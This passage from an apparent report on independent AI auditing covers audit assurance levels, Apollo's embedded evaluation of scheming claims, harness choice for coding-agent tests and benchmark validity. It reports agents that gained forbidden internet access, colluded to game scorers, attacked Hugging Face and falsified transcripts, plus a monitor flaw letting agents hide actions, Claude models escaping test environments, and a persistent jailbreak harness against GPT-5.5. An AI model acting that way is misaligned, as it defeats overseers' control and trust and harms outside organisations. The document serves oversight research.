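At every level, a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the assumptions behind it, and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically and in depth, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as API behavior.

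They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want companies, funders and governments to pay for research and pilots to make them feasible.

They argue for a scale on the grounds that audits differ in how much certainty they provide, and people who rely on them need to know the difference. They give the upper levels a wider scope to avoid what they call abstraction errors, where someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model can cause harm without reaching a customer, so an audit of released products could miss that harm.

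The order of the levels is easy to defend, since an auditor who takes less on trust can be misled in fewer ways. The boundaries between them are a matter of judgement. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether six interviews and a sample of training logs amount to AAL-2, and the levels do not translate into a probability that the conclusion is right. Choosing a level for a given company is also a judgement, which Brundage and colleagues call complex. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such checks, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would gain work if companies adopted the scale. (The paper notes that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.)

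A buyer can use the audit's level mainly to avoid inferring too much from the result. If Larkspur's agent passes an AAL-1 audit, the buyer learns something about the version the auditor saw, but very little about what Larkspur does with its unreleased models.

### How Apollo would run an embedded evaluation

An outsider can hardly judge risks across a whole company from a few weeks of API access. Embedded evaluation is one answer. In Apollo Research's version, the developer states what it believes about the safety of its models, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each statement and reports publicly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Apollo argues that any safety case about scheming must make four claims.

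For Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, the claims concern subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer's intentions. Zvi quotes them, and in slightly plainer words they are:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, somebody could detect the reasoning.

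Each claim calls for different evidence. An evaluator could challenge the claim about training by searching the training tasks for any that rewarded the model for switching off a check. One clear case would be strong evidence against the claim, but finding none would support it without proving it. The claims also depend on each other. A clean record in internal use is reassuring only if subversion would have been noticeable, so a failure of the detectability claim would also undermine the claim about internal use.

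Much of this work is what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, which examines the later stages of training before a release. The evaluator looks at versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, the model's attempts at those tasks, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

A specific claim gives the evaluator something to refute, unlike "we tested our model thoroughly". But a danger that no claim covers may go unexamined. Apollo's list of four partly addresses this by stopping a developer from choosing only comfortable claims, but it covers scheming and not, for example, biological misuse. METR's agreement with OpenAI is more open-ended. As Zvi quotes it, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and will set its own priorities within that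 run. An open search is better suited to unfamiliar failures, but readers will find it harder to tell what a clean result rules out.

### The Hugging Face incident

The argument for embedding was persuasive largely because of the incident of July 2026. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents found ways to get both. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, found each other, and began to share their results on a message board they had made. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face.

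Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The timing supports this argument, since a test shortly before release comes after training and after the company has begun using the model internally. More importantly, OpenAI (2026) describes the pre-release model involved as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so no pre-release test was due. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of models since GPT-4, but only to prepare for deployment. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

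This is a convincing objection to relying on pre-release tests. It is weaker evidence for the view, which TecnoAndroid attributes to many researchers, that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's employees already had all the access that Apollo asks for, and the attack still went on for days. An embedded evaluator would have needed to watch the right runs at the right moment, and to have someone at the company willing to stop those runs. Outsiders can more plausibly help by having a reason to look where busy staff don't, and by producing a report that the company can't quietly shelve.

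### What METR's investigators saw

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to provide a fuller set after they complained of gaps. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave them roughly $400,000 of free use of its models, which METR's funding policy allows.

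The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal answers. The raw reasoning was essential because it showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and joining in anyway. But agents had also researched how to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. A checker who asks for logs should therefore also ask whether the system being checked could have altered them.

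OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier training incidents. The agreement also excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. So the investigators did not check how the behaviour originated in training, which Apollo's argument most depends on, and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of it. The investigators were also missing a small fraction of the agents' communications. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

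OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so some of the others appear as paraphrases, which the investigators marked. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

METR admitted that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by the substance, and the report still contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI, but the worry may have softened its tone.

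According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data.

### Who decides what the public reads

A checker with full access can still be restricted to publishing very little. Under OpenAI's stated principles, as summarised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the developer and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, but the developer may protect sensitive information. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose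 whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic's terms depend on whether it has worked with the evaluator before. It said that evaluators it has worked with control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, apparently including Accenture, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides get to know each other. A right of approval is much stronger than a right to redact secrets, because a company can withhold approval without giving a reason. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control."

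Reuters' sources said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that the description fitted all its discussions. Either way, the terms in an actual contract are better evidence than the principles, and several sets of terms from 2026 are public:

| Work | What the developer could hold back | What the checker could tell readers about it |
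|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four developers | Non-public information, unless the developer approved it | Not stated in the report's summary |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information; the public got only a broad summary | Nothing about individual redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information | Whether OpenAI had removed something important |
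| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are the best of these for a reader. Since some evidence about dangerous systems has to stay secret, the right to explain how a redaction affects a conclusion is probably more useful than a narrower definition of confidential information. The explanation lets readers see when a redaction has removed the evidence for a reassuring claim. Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information needed to judge a model's risk, and no definition will remove that overlap.

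### Security, and the need to talk to people

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Stolen weights would let someone run a dangerous model without safeguards, and an evaluator who works at two companies could unintentionally carry a training method from one to the other. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, brought together experts from government, civil society and AI developers to build an Access–Risk Matrix, which maps types of access to the risks they create so that the parties can discuss safeguards for each. This is more useful than arguing about "deep access" in general, because querying an unreleased model on a company's own machine is far less dangerous than taking home a copy.

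A pilot at OpenAI suggests that a check can still be useful under tight physical security. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They still found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The public lost more from the publication terms than from the physical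 security, because OpenAI received 61 pages and everyone else got a summary.

Other measures under discussion have greater drawbacks. According to Reuters, these include having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer may deter theft, but an engineer is unlikely to admit a mistake to an outsider with a colleague from security in the room. A ban on simultaneous work seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, each of the few competent evaluators could serve only one developer at a time. Brundage and colleagues suggest less restrictive methods, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on site, or using AI to summarise what the company can't share.

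The Hugging Face investigation partly supports Chiodo's view that auditors need access to people more than to documents. The first set of data raised questions that only OpenAI's staff could answer. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. But the main findings came from messages and transcripts, and no employee could have recounted from memory what 1,200 agents had written to each other. These records are first-hand evidence of what a system did. Chiodo's point holds better for policies, meeting notes and design papers, because somebody has to explain which of them the company follows.

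Interviews also turn up things a checker would not think to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots." She criticised OpenAI's November programme because only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

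The programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, and UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not because it is unfavourable. That can be enough to check a specific claim about a specific model, but not to support a general statement that outsiders have examined OpenAI and found its practices sound.

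### Embedded evaluations by December 2026

The embedded assessments reported so far were short. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers shared their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The report also drew on an exercise at Anthropic. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast, says a red-teamer (someone who plays the attacker) spent three weeks inside the company, imagining that he was a malicious Claude and looking for a way to set up an AI system outside the company's control without getting caught. The pilot on OpenAI's monitoring also lasted three weeks, and the Hugging Face investigators had six days.

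None of the longer engagements appears to have produced a public report by early December. When Anthropic announced Accenture's work in September, the details of access and reporting had not been settled. OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo plans two reports from its four months at OpenAI, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability, but it gave no start date when it announced the pilot. METR still had only a preliminary agreement to assess monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro. METR is separately investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, Tom's Guide reports.

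## Choosing the harness when the system is a coding agent

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator needs a harness to test it as a coding agent, and the choice of harness can determine whether the agent passes. Larkspur's agent completed 27 of 50 hacking tasks. Three more would have put it at the 60% limit and blocked the release. The agent might have completed three more with a different harness, or on a second run with the same one.

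### One bug, step by step

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) traces the model Qwen3.6's attempt to fix a bug in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. At each step, the harness's designers had made a choice that could change the result.

An attempt begins with the prompt, which contains the harness's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the bug report. Harnesses vary widely in how much they send. *What Does a Harness Buy?* puts the instructions and tool descriptions at about 16,600 tokens (pieces of text, here roughly four characters each) in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent. The harness resends the whole prompt at every step. Longer instructions may prevent some mistakes, but they cost money and take up room in the model's context window.

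The model answers with a tool call, such as a request to open a file. mini-SWE-agent accepts only terminal commands, while Claude Code and OpenCode also have separate tools for reading and editing files. The choice of tools may matter less than it seems. When the researchers removed either the editing tools or the terminal from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on 45 hard tasks. A less obvious difference is that Claude Code prompts the model to continue when its reply hits the length limit, while OpenCode doesn't. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's 447 attempts ended on a cut-off reply, and 33 of those failed.

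The harness then runs the command and returns the output. In the Django attempt, one early result was 683 lines long, or 26,684 characters. mini-SWE-agent would have kept only its beginning and end, which saves room but can remove the line that explains the bug.

By turn 60, the conversation had filled half of the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once), and Lewis's harness began to shorten old results. It showed the model 512 characters of that long output and kept the full text on file. Claude Code and OpenCode also condense a growing history. mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so an attempt ends when the history no longer fits. This limit ended 11 of 45 attempts in one run with Qwen3.8-27B, although the model failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses too.

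Some harnesses intervene when the model is stuck. At turn 32 of the Django attempt, the model had repeated an earlier command without editing any code. Lewis's harness detected the loop and sent the model a message to change its approach. Such a message can help a stuck model make progress, but it can also interrupt useful repetition.

Finally, each attempt needs a stopping point. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* limited every attempt to 15 minutes and, in two of the three harnesses, to 40 turns. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. With a higher turn limit, some of the attempts that ran out of turns might have passed.

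### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the harness according to the claim that the evaluator wants to support.

A capability claim is about how much a model can do, so the evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the history while keeping the relevant details. Testing without that feature would have understated the danger. Larkspur's limit rests on the claim that the model cannot complete 60% of these tasks, which would be false if the model could do so in a better harness than the one Larkspur used.

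To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon work as an example, in which every model attempts the same tasks in a small set of reusable harnesses. When METR enlarged the task set and moved to new testing software, it retested models on the new setup so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

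A claim about safeguards should be tested with the set-up an attacker would use. UK AISI's testers found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, to build a harness that inserted the trick into the conversation and kept it there even after a refusal. They got forbidden content for all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. Someone who had typed the trick in once by hand might have concluded that the safeguards mostly held. OpenAI warns that testers can also exaggerate the risk by giving the imagined attacker more resources than a real one would have.

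The playbook leaves open how to choose a harness for testing whether a model tends to misbehave. This gap matters because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the ways the model can go wrong.

"OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which is not a coding test. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which favours no provider, and 99.9% in a second harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize uses the first score to compare models. The second is evidence of what Astra can do with good support. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard score would confuse a capability claim with a comparison and credit Astra with a lead that comes partly from the harness.

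Evaluators need to choose the token budget just as carefully. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. When more tokens would still improve the score, it is a lower bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI wants reports to describe it as one. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50 (invented figures), an attacker can expect to pay about $2,500 per success, which a criminal group might consider cheap.

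### Evidence that the harness matters a great deal

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks from real software projects. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in SEAL. However, the figures come from a leaderboard published by the vendor Morph, not from the paper's own tests, and conditions other than the harness may have differed.

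*Position* gives a wider range from another leaderboard, Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. The stated margins of error are under three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But each team chooses its own harness, and some may have tuned theirs to this benchmark, so a user with different tasks might see a much smaller gain.

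Lewis compared two configurations of one harness. Both used Qwen3.6, the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), a context window of 20,480 tokens and an eight-minute limit. The plain configuration showed the model the whole conversation and stopped when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. The other shortened old results, warned the model about loops and corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. The plain configuration solved 43 tasks and the other solved 72.

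The same package also helped three other models that Lewis had not tuned it for. Devstral, for example, went from 22 solved tasks to 53. But the experiment can't separate the effect of shortening from that of the warnings, and the better configuration took about twice as many model turns (6,517 against 3,280). Lewis counts the extra turns as part of the effect, since the plain configuration often stopped only because it had run out of room. That seems fair for someone who wants to know which harness solves more tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that the better one solves more with the same amount of computing.

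Switching harnesses can also raise one model's score and lower another's, both by large margins. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 10.5 and 14.1 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. The study doesn't test whether these gaps exceed chance, but they are a reason not to call one harness "stronger" without naming the model.

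Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, differences between harnesses are often as large as differences between comparable leading models, and sometimes larger. They accept that an experiment varying both could refute this if it found that the model matters more.

### Evidence that it often matters little

Several studies that vary both the model and the harness find that the harness has a small effect on the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models on 50 terminal tasks in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, with one attempt at each task. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. These differences are approximate because the paper's counts of solved tasks don't quite match its pass rates. The interval around the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points.

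Token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The study infers that OpenCode would also cost about 40 times as much, but this is doubtful because its totals for OpenCode include text that the model's provider had stored from earlier steps, and providers usually charge less for such text. The two vendors examined in *What Does a Harness Buy?* charge about 3% and 29% of the normal price for it. In that paper, which used real prices, the most expensive of three harnesses cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

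Differences in token use between harnesses can still distort a test that has a shared token limit. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used roughly 13,000 tokens per task and OpenCode roughly 570,000. A limit of 100,000 would hardly have affected Goose but would have cut off many of OpenCode's attempts, and the limit would have caused the resulting gap in scores.

Unlike most harness comparisons, *What Does a Harness Buy?* includes the obvious control of running the same harness twice. The researchers ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. Switching the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same share as a plain rerun, while switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, the data ruled out a difference of more than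 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons.

One result from that larger set shows how a single run can mislead an evaluator into reporting a harness effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant by the usual test.

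The exceptions involved OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of the cut-off replies, and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

This result is only partly the refutation that Zhang and colleagues invited. Their thesis concerns models of similar ability, but the seven models here solved from about 10 to 38 of the 45 tasks. With models that far apart, switching the model was bound to change the results more than switching the harness.

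Two other comparisons included leading models. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's own general-purpose harnesses for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code each made three attempts at each of 36 AI research and development tasks. Changing the harness moved the best-of-three scores by at most 0.035 and left the order of the models unchanged. The average of the three attempts moved somewhat more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, so the harness seems to have affected mainly how consistently a model performed.

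Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested agents on longer work. Each "chain" is a series of 20 programming requests on the same project, and the agent has to build on its own earlier code. It completes a chain if the project passes all the hidden tests at the end. The table shows how many of 58 chains each of four models completed in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller harnesses.

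| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | OpenHands SDK | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No harness beat the minimal one with any model. The gaps run from zero to 29 percentage points. Seven of the twelve could be chance, but the other five are losses too large for chance to explain easily, so the study doesn't support the claim, sometimes based on results like these, that harnesses don't matter. Chains failed mainly because the models didn't notice their own mistakes, and a more elaborate harness didn't help them do so.

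### Why the studies disagree

Lewis repeated the experiment on the same 169 tasks with larger context windows, and the advantage shrank until it disappeared.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain | Solved, shortened | Only plain solved | Only shortened solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

Lewis ran the three comparisons one after another, so the window may not be the only thing that changed, but the pattern makes sense because a harness that manages space well can't help much when there is plenty of it. Many current models have large windows, which probably explains a good part of why recent comparisons find so little difference between harnesses. This also suggests that the harness will matter again on jobs long enough to fill even a large window.

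The adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can matter more than the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A milder version of the problem came up in the paper's own tests. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails when the test blocks internet access, so the researchers installed the program in advance. An evaluator who missed this would have measured OpenCode without a working search tool.

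A large gap can also mean that the weaker harness was poor. Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher with Claude Code than with SEAL, but it did no better with Claude Code than with METR's harnesses. The benchmarks differ, but this suggests that SEAL may have lowered Opus's score as much as Claude Code raised it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, has a clearer example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for programming and 34% in a generalist one.

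Newer models may depend less on the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every run, whichever harness it used. On an easy benchmark, a strong model also solves nearly every task, so a better harness can't raise its score much. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of their 642 revised tasks. They too find that, for models with downloadable weights, the harness affects cost more than accuracy. But GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 model, completed fewer than half as many chains in Codex as in mini-SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues add that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than simply removing them. So a model's generation explains at most some of the disagreement.

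Sample size may explain the rest. A study like *What Does a Harness Buy?* would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five with 445. Small studies can therefore miss real effects and report false ones, and journals and leaderboards tend to draw attention to large gaps.

### Checking one gap by hand

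Take the 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5. Dan and colleagues give the size of the original public task set as 731. Suppose that both runs covered all 731 tasks once, that the tasks are a fair sample of similar work, and that each outcome is independent of the others. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.459 × 0.541 / 731 + 0.554 × 0.446 / 731) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.1 points, so the underlying gap probably lies between 4.4 and 14.6 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

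With 50 tasks per run, the margin would be about 19.5 points, so a gap of 9.5 points would mean very little. A gap of this size exceeds the margin only when each run has at least about 211 tasks. The conclusion could therefore fail if either run covered only a small part of the 731 tasks.

Even a gap larger than the margin may not come from the harness. The calculation accounts only for chance, and one run might have had a longer time limit, or internet access that let the agent look up the published fix.

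If both harnesses have run the same tasks and the results for each task are available, a better test is to count only the tasks that exactly one harness solved. In Lewis's experiment with the small window, there were 39 such tasks, of which the shortened configuration solved 34 and the plain one solved 5. If the two were equally good, each of the 39 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would come up about twice in a million tries. With the largest window, the split was 9 to 10, about what one would expect by chance.

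Treating the tasks as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because several tasks come from the same software project and may succeed or fail together. When Lewis compared whole projects and corrected for running several statistical tests, the increase in solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified was no longer statistically significant. A second measure, the share of required software tests that each repair passed, rose from 28% to 49% on average and remained significant. The effect is probably real, but the "two in a million" figure overstates how certain it is.

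### When the developer supplies the harness

The meaning of a 60% limit depends on how strong the harness is, so the harness is part of the standard that an evaluator applies. Whoever writes the limit should also specify the harness, or at least a rule for choosing it, along with the budget and the number of attempts. They should specify the harness version too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites research which found that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, and that token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness without a significant gain in score. Under a tight token limit, such updates could lower an agent's score even if the model hadn't changed.

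OpenAI asks anyone who evaluates its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is reasonable because many users will reach the model through Codex, and an outside evaluator with a minimal harness may miss abilities that those users will find within a day. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, which nobody else is as well placed to write.

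A developer facing a danger limit benefits from a low score. If evaluators use only the harness and advice that the developer provides, the developer controls how much of the model's ability they can bring out. OpenAI reduces this problem by describing Codex as a floor, which leaves evaluators free to try something stronger, as they should. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 28 chains in Codex and 32 in the minimal harness. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a developer's own product brings out the most its model can do.

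OpenAI suggests Codex as an example of an open-source harness that could be used to compare models from several developers, but the choice of harness can change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash tied at 32 chains each in mini-SWE-agent, while in Codex GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 15. A buyer who saw only the Codex result would think OpenAI's model far better. Codex may not favour OpenAI on purpose, and GLM-5.3-Flash also did worse in the other two fuller harnesses. But models can become used to the harness in which they were trained. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. It is therefore safer to compare developers' models in a harness that none of the developers makes, and preferably in a second harness too, to see whether the ranking changes.

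Suppose Larkspur's evaluator proposes three harnesses: the one Larkspur sells, a minimal one, and one the evaluator adapted for hacking. The agent does two full runs in each, all with the same generous budget, and the evaluator compares the highest average with the limit. The agent completes 27 and 28 tasks in Larkspur's harness, 24 and 26 in the minimal one, and 31 and 32 in the adapted one. It fails because its average in the adapted harness is 63%.

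Taking the highest of three averages partly selects for luck, as does reporting the best of many prompts. This is cautious when testing against a danger limit, but in a sales comparison it would overstate the agent's ability.

Larkspur might object that its customers use only its own harness. That objection is reasonable if Larkspur never sells access to the model in any other form, and the evaluator could then test the narrower claim that the product stays under the limit. But if Larkspur also sells the model through an API, an attacker can build the third harness too.

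## Testing whether the result is valid

Larkspur's agent failed because it averaged 63% in the evaluator's adapted harness. Larkspur could still argue that the score doesn't measure hacking skill. The agent might have looked up some answers, or a careless scorer might have passed attempts that achieved nothing. The agent's real ability could also be higher than the score suggests, if it refused some tasks or held back.

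OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators lists five hazards to a result's validity. Evaluation awareness is worth adding as a sixth, because it can distort tests of behaviour as well as ability.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | A task is vague or impossible, or its scoring is wrong | Down if the scorer rejects good work, up if it accepts bad work |
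| Contamination | The model saw the answer in training or can look it up | Up |
| Reward hacking | The model uses a shortcut instead of doing the task | Up, unless someone notices |
| Refusals | The model declines to try | Down |
| Deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") | The model does worse than it could | Down |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the test and acts differently | Either way |

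A plausible score is no sign that all is well, because two hazards that push in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Faulty tasks

The SWE-bench family of benchmarks takes its tasks from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code as it stood before a developer fixed it. The model's repair must then pass hidden tests taken from the developer's fix. But the developer wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so they can fail a different repair that works. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that the description never mentions. In another, the description covers only one bug, but the tests cover three because the developer fixed all three at once.

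SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined 138 of the 500 that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required code details that the problem description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features it didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

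The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, since a model seldom keeps failing those.

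OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation within months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and the flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter didn't flag.

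### What 80.3% means when 30% of the tasks are broken

The best score on those 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. Even a model that solved every sound task would need another 10.3 percentage points from broken ones to reach 80.3%:

80.3 − 70 = 10.3.

The model passed about 587 tasks, but only about 512 of the tasks in the test are sound, so at least 75 of its passes came from the 219 or so broken ones. Broken tasks account for a minimum of about 8 percentage points of the model's score if the agents' count of 200 broken tasks is right, or about 14 if the engineers' count of 249 is right.

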